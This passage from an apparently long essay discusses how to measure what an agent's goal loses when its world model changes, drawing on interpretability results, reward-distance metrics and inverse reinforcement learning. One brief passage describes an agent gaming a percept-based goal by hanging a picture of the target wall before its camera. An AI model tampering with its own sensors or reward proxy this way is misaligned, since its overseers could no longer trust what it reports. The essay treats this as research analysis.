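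This problem is general because the return map can undo any consistent error in the outward map. Two models with four states each have 24 one-to-one maps between them, and each has a return map that makes the round trip perfect. If the goal favours a single state, only six of the 24 maps assign the value to the correct state.

Researchers who train programs to turn one kind of image into another have met this problem in practice. They often have many images of each kind but no matched pairs. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that a powerful enough network can produce convincing images of the target kind while pairing them with the inputs at random. To narrow the choice of maps, the paper adds a penalty when translating an image to the other kind and back does not reproduce the original.

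The penalty rules out some translations but does not determine a single one. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) notes that a map can be invertible and produce the right kind of images without preserving the meaning of any particular image. *AlignFlow* (2019) identifies a class of models in which shuffling the coordinates of a correct map gives a different map that scores equally well on one training objective. Other objectives worked much better in its experiments, so the ambiguity may do less harm in practice than it could in theory. Even so, in an example from *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025), where a handwritten 7 should become a printed 7, several standard methods produce translations whose content does not match the original.

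*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) traces such failures to the same cause as in the reflected corridor. Some transformations rearrange the inputs but leave their distribution unchanged. If one applies such a transformation before the correct map, the outputs still have the right distribution, but a digit may turn into a different digit. The paper's remedy is one known correspondence between the two sides.

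The corridor needs just as little outside information. Knowing that new location 5 corresponds to old location 4 is enough to rule out the reflected map. So a search may need far less information from outside than the full translation, and a program can work out the rest. This limits the damage the circularity does, at least where the only ambiguity is a symmetry of this kind. Assuming that correspondence would not have helped the programmer with the charging socket, who was asking whether it is the right one.

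### When any network matches any algorithm

The corridor has so few states that a bad map is easy to spot. Work on neural networks shows what happens when the models are large and the maps are flexible. Researchers who want to know how a network solves a task often guess at a simple algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Under causal abstraction, the network carries out the algorithm if an alignment map matches the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching states. The algorithm corresponds to the old ontology and the network to the new one.

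The usual test runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. The alignment map determines which part to copy. If the match is good, the network's output should equal the algorithm's output when the corresponding variable is copied. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

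- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always lead to different internal states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches every network. The internal state still identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input. Because some internal state leads to each output, the map can then move the network to a state that gives the required answer. The map itself ends up carrying out the algorithm. Similarly, with the probabilistic maps in the corridor, a suitable φ could turn the old goal into any new goal.

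The experiments used three kinds of map: one that takes neurons as they are, a linear one that in effect rotates the space of internal states, and a nonlinear one that is itself a reversible neural network. In a task called hierarchical equality, a small network receives two pairs of objects and has to determine whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. With linear maps, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the algorithm's variables were easiest to find early in the network. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Sutter and colleagues then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached over 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

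The other main task was to identify an indirect object. Given a text in which Ann and Ben go to a market and Ben gives a pear to someone, a language model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's last assumption.

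Two further results show that a match that exists in principle can be hard to find or use. On hierarchical equality, one algorithm stores the first object and computes the rest from there. The nonlinear maps stayed at around 50 per cent for this algorithm, although they could exceed 99 per cent on a training set of only 1,000 examples. On the names task, maps trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names.

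Even so, a near-perfect fit is very weak evidence when the search can use maps this flexible. The search found an algorithm even in the network with random weights, which had none to preserve. A search over equally flexible translations of a goal would have the same defect, because a high score would show only that the map was flexible. Fixing both sides also doesn't guarantee a single candidate map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given pair of causal models can have more than one alignment map between them.

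### Restricting the maps

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers in this field already use linear ones, assuming that networks store information in directions of their internal space. Sutter and colleagues found that as the largest Pythia model learned the names task, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the complex nonlinear maps were near perfect from the start. They were inclined to count this in favour of linear maps but could not formally justify doing so.

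Linear maps now seem to have a similar weakness. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes how such a map can join two unrelated directions in a network. Suppose one direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine them into a single apparent feature. Copying this feature from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man then makes the verb plural, as if the network followed a rule that women take plural verbs.

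English has no such rule, and a competent language model does not follow one. But Sutter and colleagues found a map of this kind in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They also proved that an invertible linear map of this kind always exists if one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the groups of inputs are compact enough and far enough apart. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

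A researcher could easily have believed their other example. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has an internal "carry" variable, then switching it off should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible map, which adds a linear transformation of just two dimensions, appeared to find it. Yet when Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Its addition evidently depended little on them, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

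The score did not reveal the mistake in either case. The researchers relied on their knowledge of English grammar to find the one with the verbs, and ran a different experiment on the model to find the one with the sums. Both are good ways to reject a map, but they use information that was not available to the search.

A stricter class of maps can also miss real structure. Linear maps, for example, will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Anyone who translates a goal faces the same choice. If we allow only simple maps, we may exclude a faithful but complicated translation and mistake its absence for a loss of content, but with complicated maps we may find a translation where none exists. The amount of loss therefore depends on how much complexity we permit, and the two models do not determine how much that should be.

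Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider networks that represent each concept with a block of several coordinates. Two networks may use different coordinates inside the same block. They proved that re-coding each block separately, in any reversible way, and then rearranging the coordinates preserves every match between blocks and concepts. Every other reversible re-coding breaks at least one match.

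Their example of a harmful re-coding has two yes-or-no coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each standing for its own concept. The re-coding replaces x₁ with a coordinate that is 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and leaves x₂ alone. No information is lost, but the concept that used to depend on x₁ now depends on both coordinates. Miller's term "minnesotan" combines "hot" and "rainy" in almost the same way. The theorem puts Miller's vocabulary outside the safe class if we start with "hot", "rainy" and "windy" as the blocks, and the ordinary vocabulary outside if we start with Miller's terms. Because the theorem takes the blocks as given, it can't be used to decide which set to start with.

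The guarantee also assumes that someone updates the match between blocks and concepts whenever the coding changes. In the accompanying experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference network and ten others on artificial data, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They transferred changes to a concept from the reference network to those four with small errors. For the transfer, they used examples labelled with the concepts' true values, and fed both networks the same observations to see which blocks corresponded. An agent that keeps its old model could likewise feed the same observations to its old and new models to learn which states tend to go together. This evidence would again come from the agent's sensors.

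### Choosing the map that predicts best

Perhaps it does not matter that bad maps can fit the data we have, as long as they fail on new data. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend a view like this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They connect the theorem about networks to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, if computation is defined loosely enough, it is trivial to say that a physical system carries one out. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that a network implements any algorithm that some permitted map can match to it, and that we can use the map to control the network accordingly. But they think few of these matches explain anything, because a good explanation should help us predict what the system will do in situations we have not yet observed.

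Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If the child has learned a general method, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A map that works only for the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which linear maps helped predict whether language models would succeed at altered tasks, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. Their view is also supported by the maps that fitted the original names perfectly but failed with new ones.

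This is a considerable improvement on choosing the map with the best fit, because it gives us a reason independent of the goal to reject translations that amount to a long list of special cases. However, two maps can predict equally well and assign value to different things, so good predictions aren't enough to translate a goal.

Suppose the agent in the corridor sees only whether it is at an end, not which end. It can stay put or step in a random direction. The programmers, who can see the corridor from outside, want it at the right end. The best-fitting map and its reflection now predict exactly the same observations after any sequence of actions, without anyone swapping symbols, so no further testing can distinguish them. But one map puts the value at the right end and the other at the left. De Blanc requires that φ be an exact match whenever the two models have the same structure, but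 a symmetrical model has more than one exact match with itself.

I think such perfect symmetry is rare. In a detailed model of the world, diamonds have thousands of connections to other things, so a map that confused them with glass would soon make bad predictions. Testing predictions will therefore often eliminate the most extreme mistranslations. But predictive accuracy does not weigh errors by how much they matter to the goal. Suppose the new model has 1,000 equally common situations and the goal concerns just one of them. Map A mistranslates only that situation, while map B translates it correctly but gets ten others wrong. If each mistranslation leads to one bad prediction, map A is right 99.9 per cent of the time and map B 99 per cent, so we would choose map A and lose the whole goal.

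The designers could reduce this risk by giving more weight to the old states that the goal ranks highest, since they already know the values of those states. The search would then favor translations that give those states good counterparts. This would not settle how to value new states that had no counterpart, such as diamonds made of carbon-14.

In the original corridor, where the agent can tell the ends apart, one of the two readings predicts better than the other. The right-end map predicts the correct sensor output at every new location, while the fourth-location map is wrong at locations 4 and 5. But a programmer who cared about the charging socket could still want the agent at location 4. The best predictor follows the wall because the sensors register it, and the agent's observations don't show that the wall was what mattered to the programmer.

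We could instead require the map to predict what the agent itself will do, which is closer to what Geiger and colleagues have in mind. This can show which goal the agent now has, but not, by itself, whether that is the goal it should have kept. If a faulty update has left the agent heading for location 4, the fourth-location reading will predict its behaviour perfectly, and we will measure no loss against that reading.

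Geiger and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for representation. A network might compare pictures correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in describes the network more accurately than the simple algorithm does. But under that description the network makes no mistake, because it does exactly what the algorithm prescribes. To say that it has misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer it for its simplicity, or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error to correct. To say that an agent has lost part of its goal, we need a similar reason to prefer a translation that does not fit the agent's behaviour.

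## Does comparing behaviour avoid the need for a standard?

A designer may care more about what the agent does with a goal than about how the goal looks in the new model. On this view, we don't need to compare two utility functions state by state. We can let the agent pursue the translated goal and ask how badly it does by the original one. This reply denies step 2 of the argument, since the two models share their actions even though their locations differ.

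### Regret in the corridor

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Let J₁(π) be the score that policy π earns by goal 1. If π₁ is a best policy for goal 1 and π₂ is the policy the agent chooses for goal 2, then the regret of pursuing goal 2 is

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)

The regret is zero if an agent that aims at goal 2 happens to serve goal 1 as well as any agent could.

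In the five-location corridor, let J be the long-run share of time the agent spends at its target. De Blanc's agent can stay in place only by stepping into an end wall. On the right-end reading, it can stay at location 5 forever and score 1. On the fourth-location reading, it has to leave location 4 as soon as it arrives, so it can score at most 1/2, by alternating between location 4 and either neighbour.

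| Policy | Score by the right-end reading | Score by the fourth-location reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at location 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate between 4 and 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alternate between 4 and 3 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose the right-end reading is the original goal and the agent wrongly adopts the fourth-location reading. Its regret is 1/2 if it alternates between locations 4 and 5, and 1 if it alternates between locations 4 and 3. Both policies score equally well under the goal it adopted, so the size of the loss depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

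Now suppose the fourth-location reading is the original and the agent wrongly heads for the right end. Its regret is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. But no policy scores more than 1/2 under that reading, so the agent has lost all it could have gained. To account for this, we can divide each regret by the difference between the best and worst possible scores.

| Original goal | What the agent does | Regret | Regret as a share of the range |
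|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | Alternates between 4 and 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right end | Alternates between 4 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth location | Stands at 5 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the agent breaks its tie in favour of location 5, the two mistakes are equally bad before the division and unequal after it; if it favours location 3, the reverse is true. The regrets also depend on the agent's motor commands. If a third command kept the agent in place, an agent with the fourth-location goal would always stand at location 4, and every regret in the table would be 1, although neither goal had changed.

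Worst-case regret removes the dependence on ties. Imagine that the agent switches from some policy A to a policy B that goal 2 ranks at least as high. The worst-case regret is the largest loss by goal 1 that such a switch can cause:

max [J₁(B) − J₁(A)] · (−1), over all A and B with J₂(B) ≥ J₂(A)

As a share of the range, worst-case regret is 1 for both mistakes in the corridor. For example, the fourth-location goal gives 0 both to staying at the right end and to moving to the left end for good. It therefore permits an agent at the right end to move, which loses all the value available under the right-end goal. However, worst-case regret is also 1 for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, and for one that wants to stand at the left end. The measure no longer depends on luck, but it cannot rank these bad translations.

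### Turning regret into a distance between goals

Measuring regret directly means finding good policies, which can take a lot of computation. It can also mislead, because a poor result may come from a bad goal or from a failure to train the agent on a good one. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) therefore introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares goals without training an agent. They designed it so that a small distance between two goals guarantees a small regret.

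Work of this kind states goals as reward functions. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. The score J(π) of a policy π is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount rate γ is below 1.

The first task is to find out which changes to a reward function make no difference. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem that, in any fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number.

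Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adjusts the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

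The third change redistributes reward over next states. Suppose a step leads to a dry square or a wet one with equal probability. A reward of 1 for the dry square and 0 for the wet one has the same expected value as a reward of 1/2 for either, because no policy can influence which one comes up. This equivalence depends on the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action.

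The next task is to reduce all equivalent reward functions to one standard form. In one of Skalse and colleagues' recipes, we pick any fixed policy and let V(s) be the total reward it can expect from state s onwards. The standard form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

where E averages over the states S′ to which the action may lead. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s) and V(S′) by Φ(S′), which exactly cancels what it added to the reward. The averaging removes any redistribution. Dividing the result by its overall size removes the scale, and an ordinary distance between the two standard forms completes the measure. Skalse and colleagues call any distance built in this way a STARC metric, for standardised reward comparison.

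EPIC has the same plan but a different standard form, which needs no transition model because it averages rewards over all pairs of states, whether or not the agent can step from one to the other. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised reward functions and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

D is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret of following one goal's best policy instead of the other's is at most a multiple of D, even in environments where the actions have different effects.

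Skalse and colleagues object that this multiple grows with the size of the rewards. Rewards can be very large even when the best and worst policies score almost the same, so an agent could lose most of the possible gain while the EPIC distance remained small. The EPIC distance can also be positive between two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

STARC metrics have neither defect. For each of them there are positive constants L and U such that

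L · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂)

where the regret is a share of the range and R₁ is not indifferent between all policies. A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues also proved that any other distance with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors, so there is little room for a better one of the same kind.

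They tested this on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated distances from samples. The estimate was about 0.90 for a reshaped copy of the original goal, whose true distance was 0, and 1.71 for the opposite goal. The estimates ranked the goals correctly, but a designer who had set a limit of 0.5 would have stopped an agent that had lost none of its original goal.

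### The cost of depending on a transition model

Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between goals can put a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies score the same, so regret is zero however different the two goals are. STARC metrics do give a lower bound on regret, because they apply to one environment at a time. Skalse and colleagues do not regard this restriction as serious, since one can usually sample what happens in the environment of interest. But an agent that has just replaced its world model has usually replaced its transition model too, so a STARC distance computed with the old transition model may describe an environment that does not exist.

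Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) observed in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC, because it avoids using a transition model, needs the reward for physically impossible steps, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A reward function learned from experience will give such steps arbitrary values. Their own measure, DARD, uses a transition model to keep closer to steps that can happen. They concede that, without knowledge of the transitions, one could justifiably count two reward functions as different even if they disagree only about impossible steps. Whether a disagreement matters therefore depends on what one takes to be possible, and a change of world model can alter that.

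Even possible steps may be missing from the data. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) introduces a distance for this situation, called SRRD, which averages over more varied groups of steps, chosen so that the data are likely to include at least some of each. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper's bound on the error that remains from shaping is a third as large for SRRD as for EPIC, and half as large as for DARD.

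In one experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from reward functions that differed only by shaping, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD gave the distances closest to 0, even when movement restrictions kept the data to under 10 per cent of all conceivable steps. In seven other tests, each with four kinds of reward, they used the distances to identify which agent a reward function belonged to. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With one kind of learned reward in a drone-combat simulation, SRRD identified 78.3 per cent correctly, compared with 63.7 for EPIC and 65.1 for DARD.

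This is real progress on missing data, but a change of world model leaves a different kind of gap. When the data lack a step, the goal can still score it. The old corridor goal has no value for a fifth location, and exploring the new corridor will not supply one.

### What the original goal has to score

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all compare two reward functions over the same states. Likewise, J₁ had to score policies in the new corridor in the corridor calculation. But the original goal gave values only to the four old locations, so giving new location 5 a value of 1 assumes the right-end reading. The first table has a column for each reading, and the programmer has to know which column is J₁ before calculating regret.

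If we use a translation map to extend the old goal to the new states, the zero from the earlier argument returns. Write J_φ for the score by the translated goal U∘φ, and let π_φ be a best policy for that goal. An agent that adopts U∘φ and plans well has a regret of

J_φ(π_φ) − J_φ(π_φ) = 0

for every φ, including one that sends the agent to the wrong end. So regret changes what we compare, from values to consequences, but it still needs the original goal to evaluate those consequences.

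Some recent measures do allow the two sides to have different states. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between a state s of one environment and a state s′ of another with the same actions:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ · W }

Here W is the distance between the states that action a leads to from s and from s′. If the outcome is random, W is the lowest average distance across all ways of pairing the possible next states. The definition refers to itself, so the calculation starts with all distances at zero and updates them until they settle. The resulting distance between s and s′ is always at least as large as the difference between the best scores attainable from them.

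Suppose each moment at the target earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. An agent at the right end of the old corridor can then earn 10 in total. On the right-end reading, an agent at new location 5 can also earn 10, and the distance between the two places is about 2.5. On the fourth-location reading, the agent has to leave its target at every other moment, so it can earn at most about 5.3. Every new location is therefore at least 4.7 away from the old right end. The right-end reading gives the closer match under this measure, without anyone having to supply a map.

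This result is better than a score of zero for every translation, but it comes from movement, rewards and the shared names of the actions. If the programmer cared about the charging socket, the measure gives the wrong goal a better score, because the agent cannot stand still beside the socket as it could in the old corridor.

The scores also depend heavily on the names of the actions. Under the goal of standing at the left end, every new location is at least 9 away from the old right end, because stepping right keeps the old agent at its target and takes the new one away from its own. A later paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025), extends the measure to environments with different actions by comparing each action with its closest counterpart. The left-end goal then scores exactly as well as the right-end goal, because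 reversing the corridor and swapping the two actions turns one into the other. The shared action names were part of the reference ontology, as the fixed sensor labels were in de Blanc's search.

A common scale is also part of the standard. Doubling every reward under the right-end reading leaves the agent's choices unchanged but raises the distance between the two right ends from 2.5 to at least 10.

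Tao and colleagues also prove a limit on the regret of a policy carried from one environment to another by a map from new states to old ones. They assume that the new environment already has its own reward function. This suits an engineer who trains a controller in simulation and installs it in a real network, because success means the same thing in both places. After an ontological crisis, the agent is still looking for the new reward function.

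*TERRA* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of any map between two such environments. The bound depends on the distances between state-action pairs within each environment, measured by their rewards and where they lead. If no way of pairing the two sides keeps those distances nearly the same, every map must make a sizeable error under certain conditions. Designers could use the bound to detect when no translation will fit well. But reversing a corridor preserves all its internal distances, so the bound cannot distinguish a translation from its mirror image. It also requires a reward function for each environment.

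### Comparing only what the agent sees and does

A stricter version of the reply drops states and keeps only percepts and actions. The agent's goal might be to see the right end as much of the time as possible. Such a goal needs no translation as long as the agent keeps its sensors.

De Blanc objects that an agent can manipulate such a proxy, and the same objection applies to a measure of loss. An agent that hangs a picture of the right-hand wall in front of its camera has the same percepts as one standing at the right end, so a measure based on percepts would show no loss. De Blanc grants that humans and other animals rely partly on such rewards.

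A more promising way to use percepts is to keep the old goal about locations, treat the agent's new policy as a rule that turns a history of percepts into an action, and run that rule in a simulation of the old corridor. The old goal can score everything that happens in the simulation, and the rule needs only symbols that both models share, so we need no map between them.

The test separates the two readings. The agent starts at the left end. If it always steps right, it reaches old location 4, stays there and scores 1. Under the fourth-location reading, it might take three steps right and then alternate between left and right. In the old corridor, it is then at location 4 half the time, so its regret is 1/2.

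The test leaves out the cases that matter most. An agent that walks right from the left end of the old corridor observes "neither end" twice and then "right end". In the new corridor, it observes "neither end" three times. An agent could therefore step right until it observes "neither end" three times in a row, then turn round and walk left for ever. In the old corridor it would never turn round, so it would score 1 and have no regret. In the new corridor it would end up at the left wall and score 0 on both readings.

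The agent goes wrong after exactly the observations that showed the old model was false. The old model rules those observations out, so no simulation of it will produce them. A model that involves chance might only make them unlikely, but then they would have little effect on the average score.

### Different goals with the same behaviour

Behaviour can also conceal a change of goal. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the user has no complaint. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

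The corridor has the same problem in a milder form. An agent with the values (0, 0, 0, 0.2, 1) and an agent with the right-end goal both stand at location 5, so the regret is zero in both directions. If someone walls off location 5, the first agent will stand at location 4, while the second will have no preference among the remaining locations.

Worst-case regret does detect this change, because it depends on how the goals rank all policies, including ones the agent would never choose. For example, one policy spends a tenth of the time at the right end and almost all the rest at the left end, and another alternates between locations 3 and 4. Both score about 0.1 under the altered goal, but under the right-end goal the first scores 0.1 and the second scores 0. The worst-case regret is therefore 0.1, but we could calculate it only because both goals were written down. Someone who watches the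 agent stand at location 5 cannot tell which goal it has.

Inverse reinforcement learning could be used to infer the new goal from a longer record of behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that several reward functions usually fit the same policy, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. An observer also has to assume how goals lead to actions, for example that the agent always chooses the best action or that it makes random mistakes.

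Small errors in the model used to infer a goal from behaviour can have large effects. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an observer who has the agent's discount rate slightly wrong. They measure the distance between goals with a STARC metric that runs from 0 to 1, on which unrelated goals are roughly 0.5 or more apart. For the usual models of behaviour, even the smallest error in the rate makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred goal is less than 0.5 from the true one.

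Potential shaping explains why. The observer can add any multiple of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the inferred reward function, with γ set to the observer's discount rate, without changing the predicted behaviour. But the addition does make a difference at the agent's own discount rate, and a large enough multiple of it outweighs everything else in the goal. The theorem is about the worst case, and an observer who knows something about the likely goals may do much better.

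Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the transition model, which is more troubling here. To infer an agent's goal from its actions, an observer has to know what the agent expects those actions to lead to, and a change of world model changes those expectations. An observer who still interprets the agent by its old model could conclude that its goal has changed when only its beliefs have, or miss a change in its goal.

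### When people agree on the outcomes

Regret is a good measure when people can say which outcomes matter without using either of the agent's models. Suppose the programmer decides that the corridor task is meant only to keep the agent's battery charged. An engineer can read the charge from a meter, however many locations the agent believes in. J₁ is then the average charge, and the regret is the charge lost by following the new goal instead of the best policy. The calculation isn't circular, because the programmer has stated what the old goal was for.

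Agreed outcomes also help with the choice of a distance. Even when the goal was settled as the right end, whether the fourth-location reading or total indifference was the greater loss depended on the distance chosen. Regret measures both mistakes in time lost at the right end. An indifferent agent that steps left or right at random spends a fifth of its time at each location, so its regret is 4/5. This is higher than the fourth-location agent's regret if that agent alternates between locations 4 and 5, and lower if it alternates between 4 and 3. The ranking still depends on how the agent breaks this tie, but an engineer can find that out by watching it.

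Errors in a translation add no regret if they lose no value. Ten errors would add none if they didn't change what the agent did, even though a single error in the one situation that mattered could lose everything.

The benefit is clearest for the machine that controls the weather. If its designers score each of the eight possible states by giving one point for each match with their hot, rainy, windy ideal, the ideal scores 3. Cold, rainy, windy weather scores 2, a regret of 1, and cold, dry, still weather scores 0, a regret of 3. Someone who describes the same states as minnesotan or arizonan will look up the same scores and calculate the same regrets. The designers can still disagree about how much rain is worth compared with wind, but that disagreement is about what they want, and they can express it in either vocabulary.

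## Can the loss be defined as what no re-description changes?

Once the weather machine's designers had scored the eight states, the regrets were the same in both vocabularies. Perhaps we should require this of every measure, and count as loss only what no acceptable re-description changes. Ratios of lengths work this way, since a plank that is twice as long as another in feet is also twice as long in metres. Patrick Suppes gives a similar example in *Measurement Empirical Meaningfulness and Three Valued Logic*, where one can agree that the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth without asking about units. If lost goal content were like these ratios, the choice of reference ontology would not affect it, and step 4 of the argument would fail.

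### Relabelling both goals together

The reply needs a definite set of acceptable re-descriptions, and mathematicians usually require such a set to be a group. This means that the set includes a re-description that changes nothing, that for every re-description it includes one that undoes it, and that applying any two in turn has the same effect as applying a single one from the set. Changes of unit, for example, form a group. Converting feet to metres undoes converting metres to feet, and converting metres to feet and then feet to inches is the same as converting metres to inches.

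In the corridor, the simplest re-descriptions are relabellings, which give the locations new numbers. Write U∘g for the goal U after the relabelling g. A distance d between goals can be invariant in two ways:

- Joint invariance: d(U∘g, U′∘g) = d(U, U′), where the same relabelling applies to both goals.
- Separate invariance: d(U∘g, U′∘h) = d(U, U′), where each goal has its own relabelling.

Joint invariance is hard to object to. If we number the locations from the right instead of the left in both goals, the goals should still disagree on the same number of locations. But we can apply one relabelling to both goals only if they are about the same locations. If one goal is over four locations and the other is over five, we still need a translation map first, so joint invariance does not avoid step 3.

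Williams (2012) gives an example with names and predicates in *Davidson on reference*. Suppose "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, Beth, and "runs" is true of anyone who is the best friend of a runner. "Asa runs" is then true when Beth is the best friend of someone who runs. If no two people share a best friend, this is exactly when Asa runs, so the two changes cancel out. If we change only the name, "Asa runs" is true when Beth runs.

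Requiring joint invariance under every relabelling prevents Miller's reversal, but it also makes a measure very coarse. We can relabel any two different states as any other two, so whenever two goals each favour a single state, and those states differ, the distance between the goals must be the same. For the machine that controls the weather, a goal of cold, rainy, windy weather, which has one error, is then as far from the hot, rainy, windy ideal as a goal of cold, dry, still weather, which has three.

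### Relabelling each goal on its own

Separate invariance needs no shared states, so it would let us compare the two goals without a map. But suppose some allowed relabelling g turns the old goal into the new one, so that U′ = U∘g. Then

d(U, U′) = d(U, U∘g) = d(U, U) = 0

The measure finds no loss in any goal that we can reach from the old one by an allowed relabelling.

Suppose the corridor keeps its four locations and the agent's goal changes from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 0). If we allow every permutation, only the unordered list of values {1, 0, 0, 0} stays the same. Both goals have this list, so moving the goal from the right end to the left end counts as no loss.

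We can allow fewer relabellings by requiring them to preserve some feature of the corridor:

| What a relabelling must preserve | Relabellings allowed | Interchangeable locations | Where the goal can move from the right end without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | All four | Anywhere |
| Which locations are one step apart | 2 | 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | The left end |
| What the agent sees | 2 | 2 and 3 | Nowhere |
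| Both steps and sights | 1 | None | Nowhere |

If we preserve only the dynamics, meaning which locations are one step apart, we can still reflect the corridor, provided that the two motor commands can also swap names, as before. Under this group of re-descriptions, we can still distinguish an end from a middle location. In the five-location corridor, we could distinguish the right-end reading from the fourth-location reading, but not from a goal of standing at the left end.

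When a relabelling must preserve both steps and sights, no two locations are interchangeable. But then the only relabelling left is the one that changes nothing. Every measure is invariant under it, so requiring invariance rules none of them out. To compare the old corridor with the new one, we also have to decide that the sensor reading "right end" means the same in both. De Blanc's search depended on the same decision, so we still need the reference ontology that invariance was supposed to make unnecessary.

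### Newman's objection

If every relabelling is allowed, almost nothing is left to compare. A similar result came up in a philosophical dispute about scientific knowledge. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world but not the intrinsic character of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would be nearly empty, because any collection with enough members has some system of relations with whatever structure we like (Votsis 2003, *Is Structure Not Enough?*).

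The proof shows how to construct the relations. For example, we can pair a spoon, a stamp, a shoe and a key with locations 1 to 4 of the corridor, and call two of these objects "adjacent" if their locations are one step apart. The four objects then have the structure of the corridor, and the same method works for any other structure. So if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things there are, or at least that there are enough for that structure.

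One could count only real or important relations and dismiss invented ones like this "adjacent". Newman considered this and answered that someone who knows only the structure cannot tell which relations are real. Russell accepted the objection in a letter and gave up the claim that we can know only structure.

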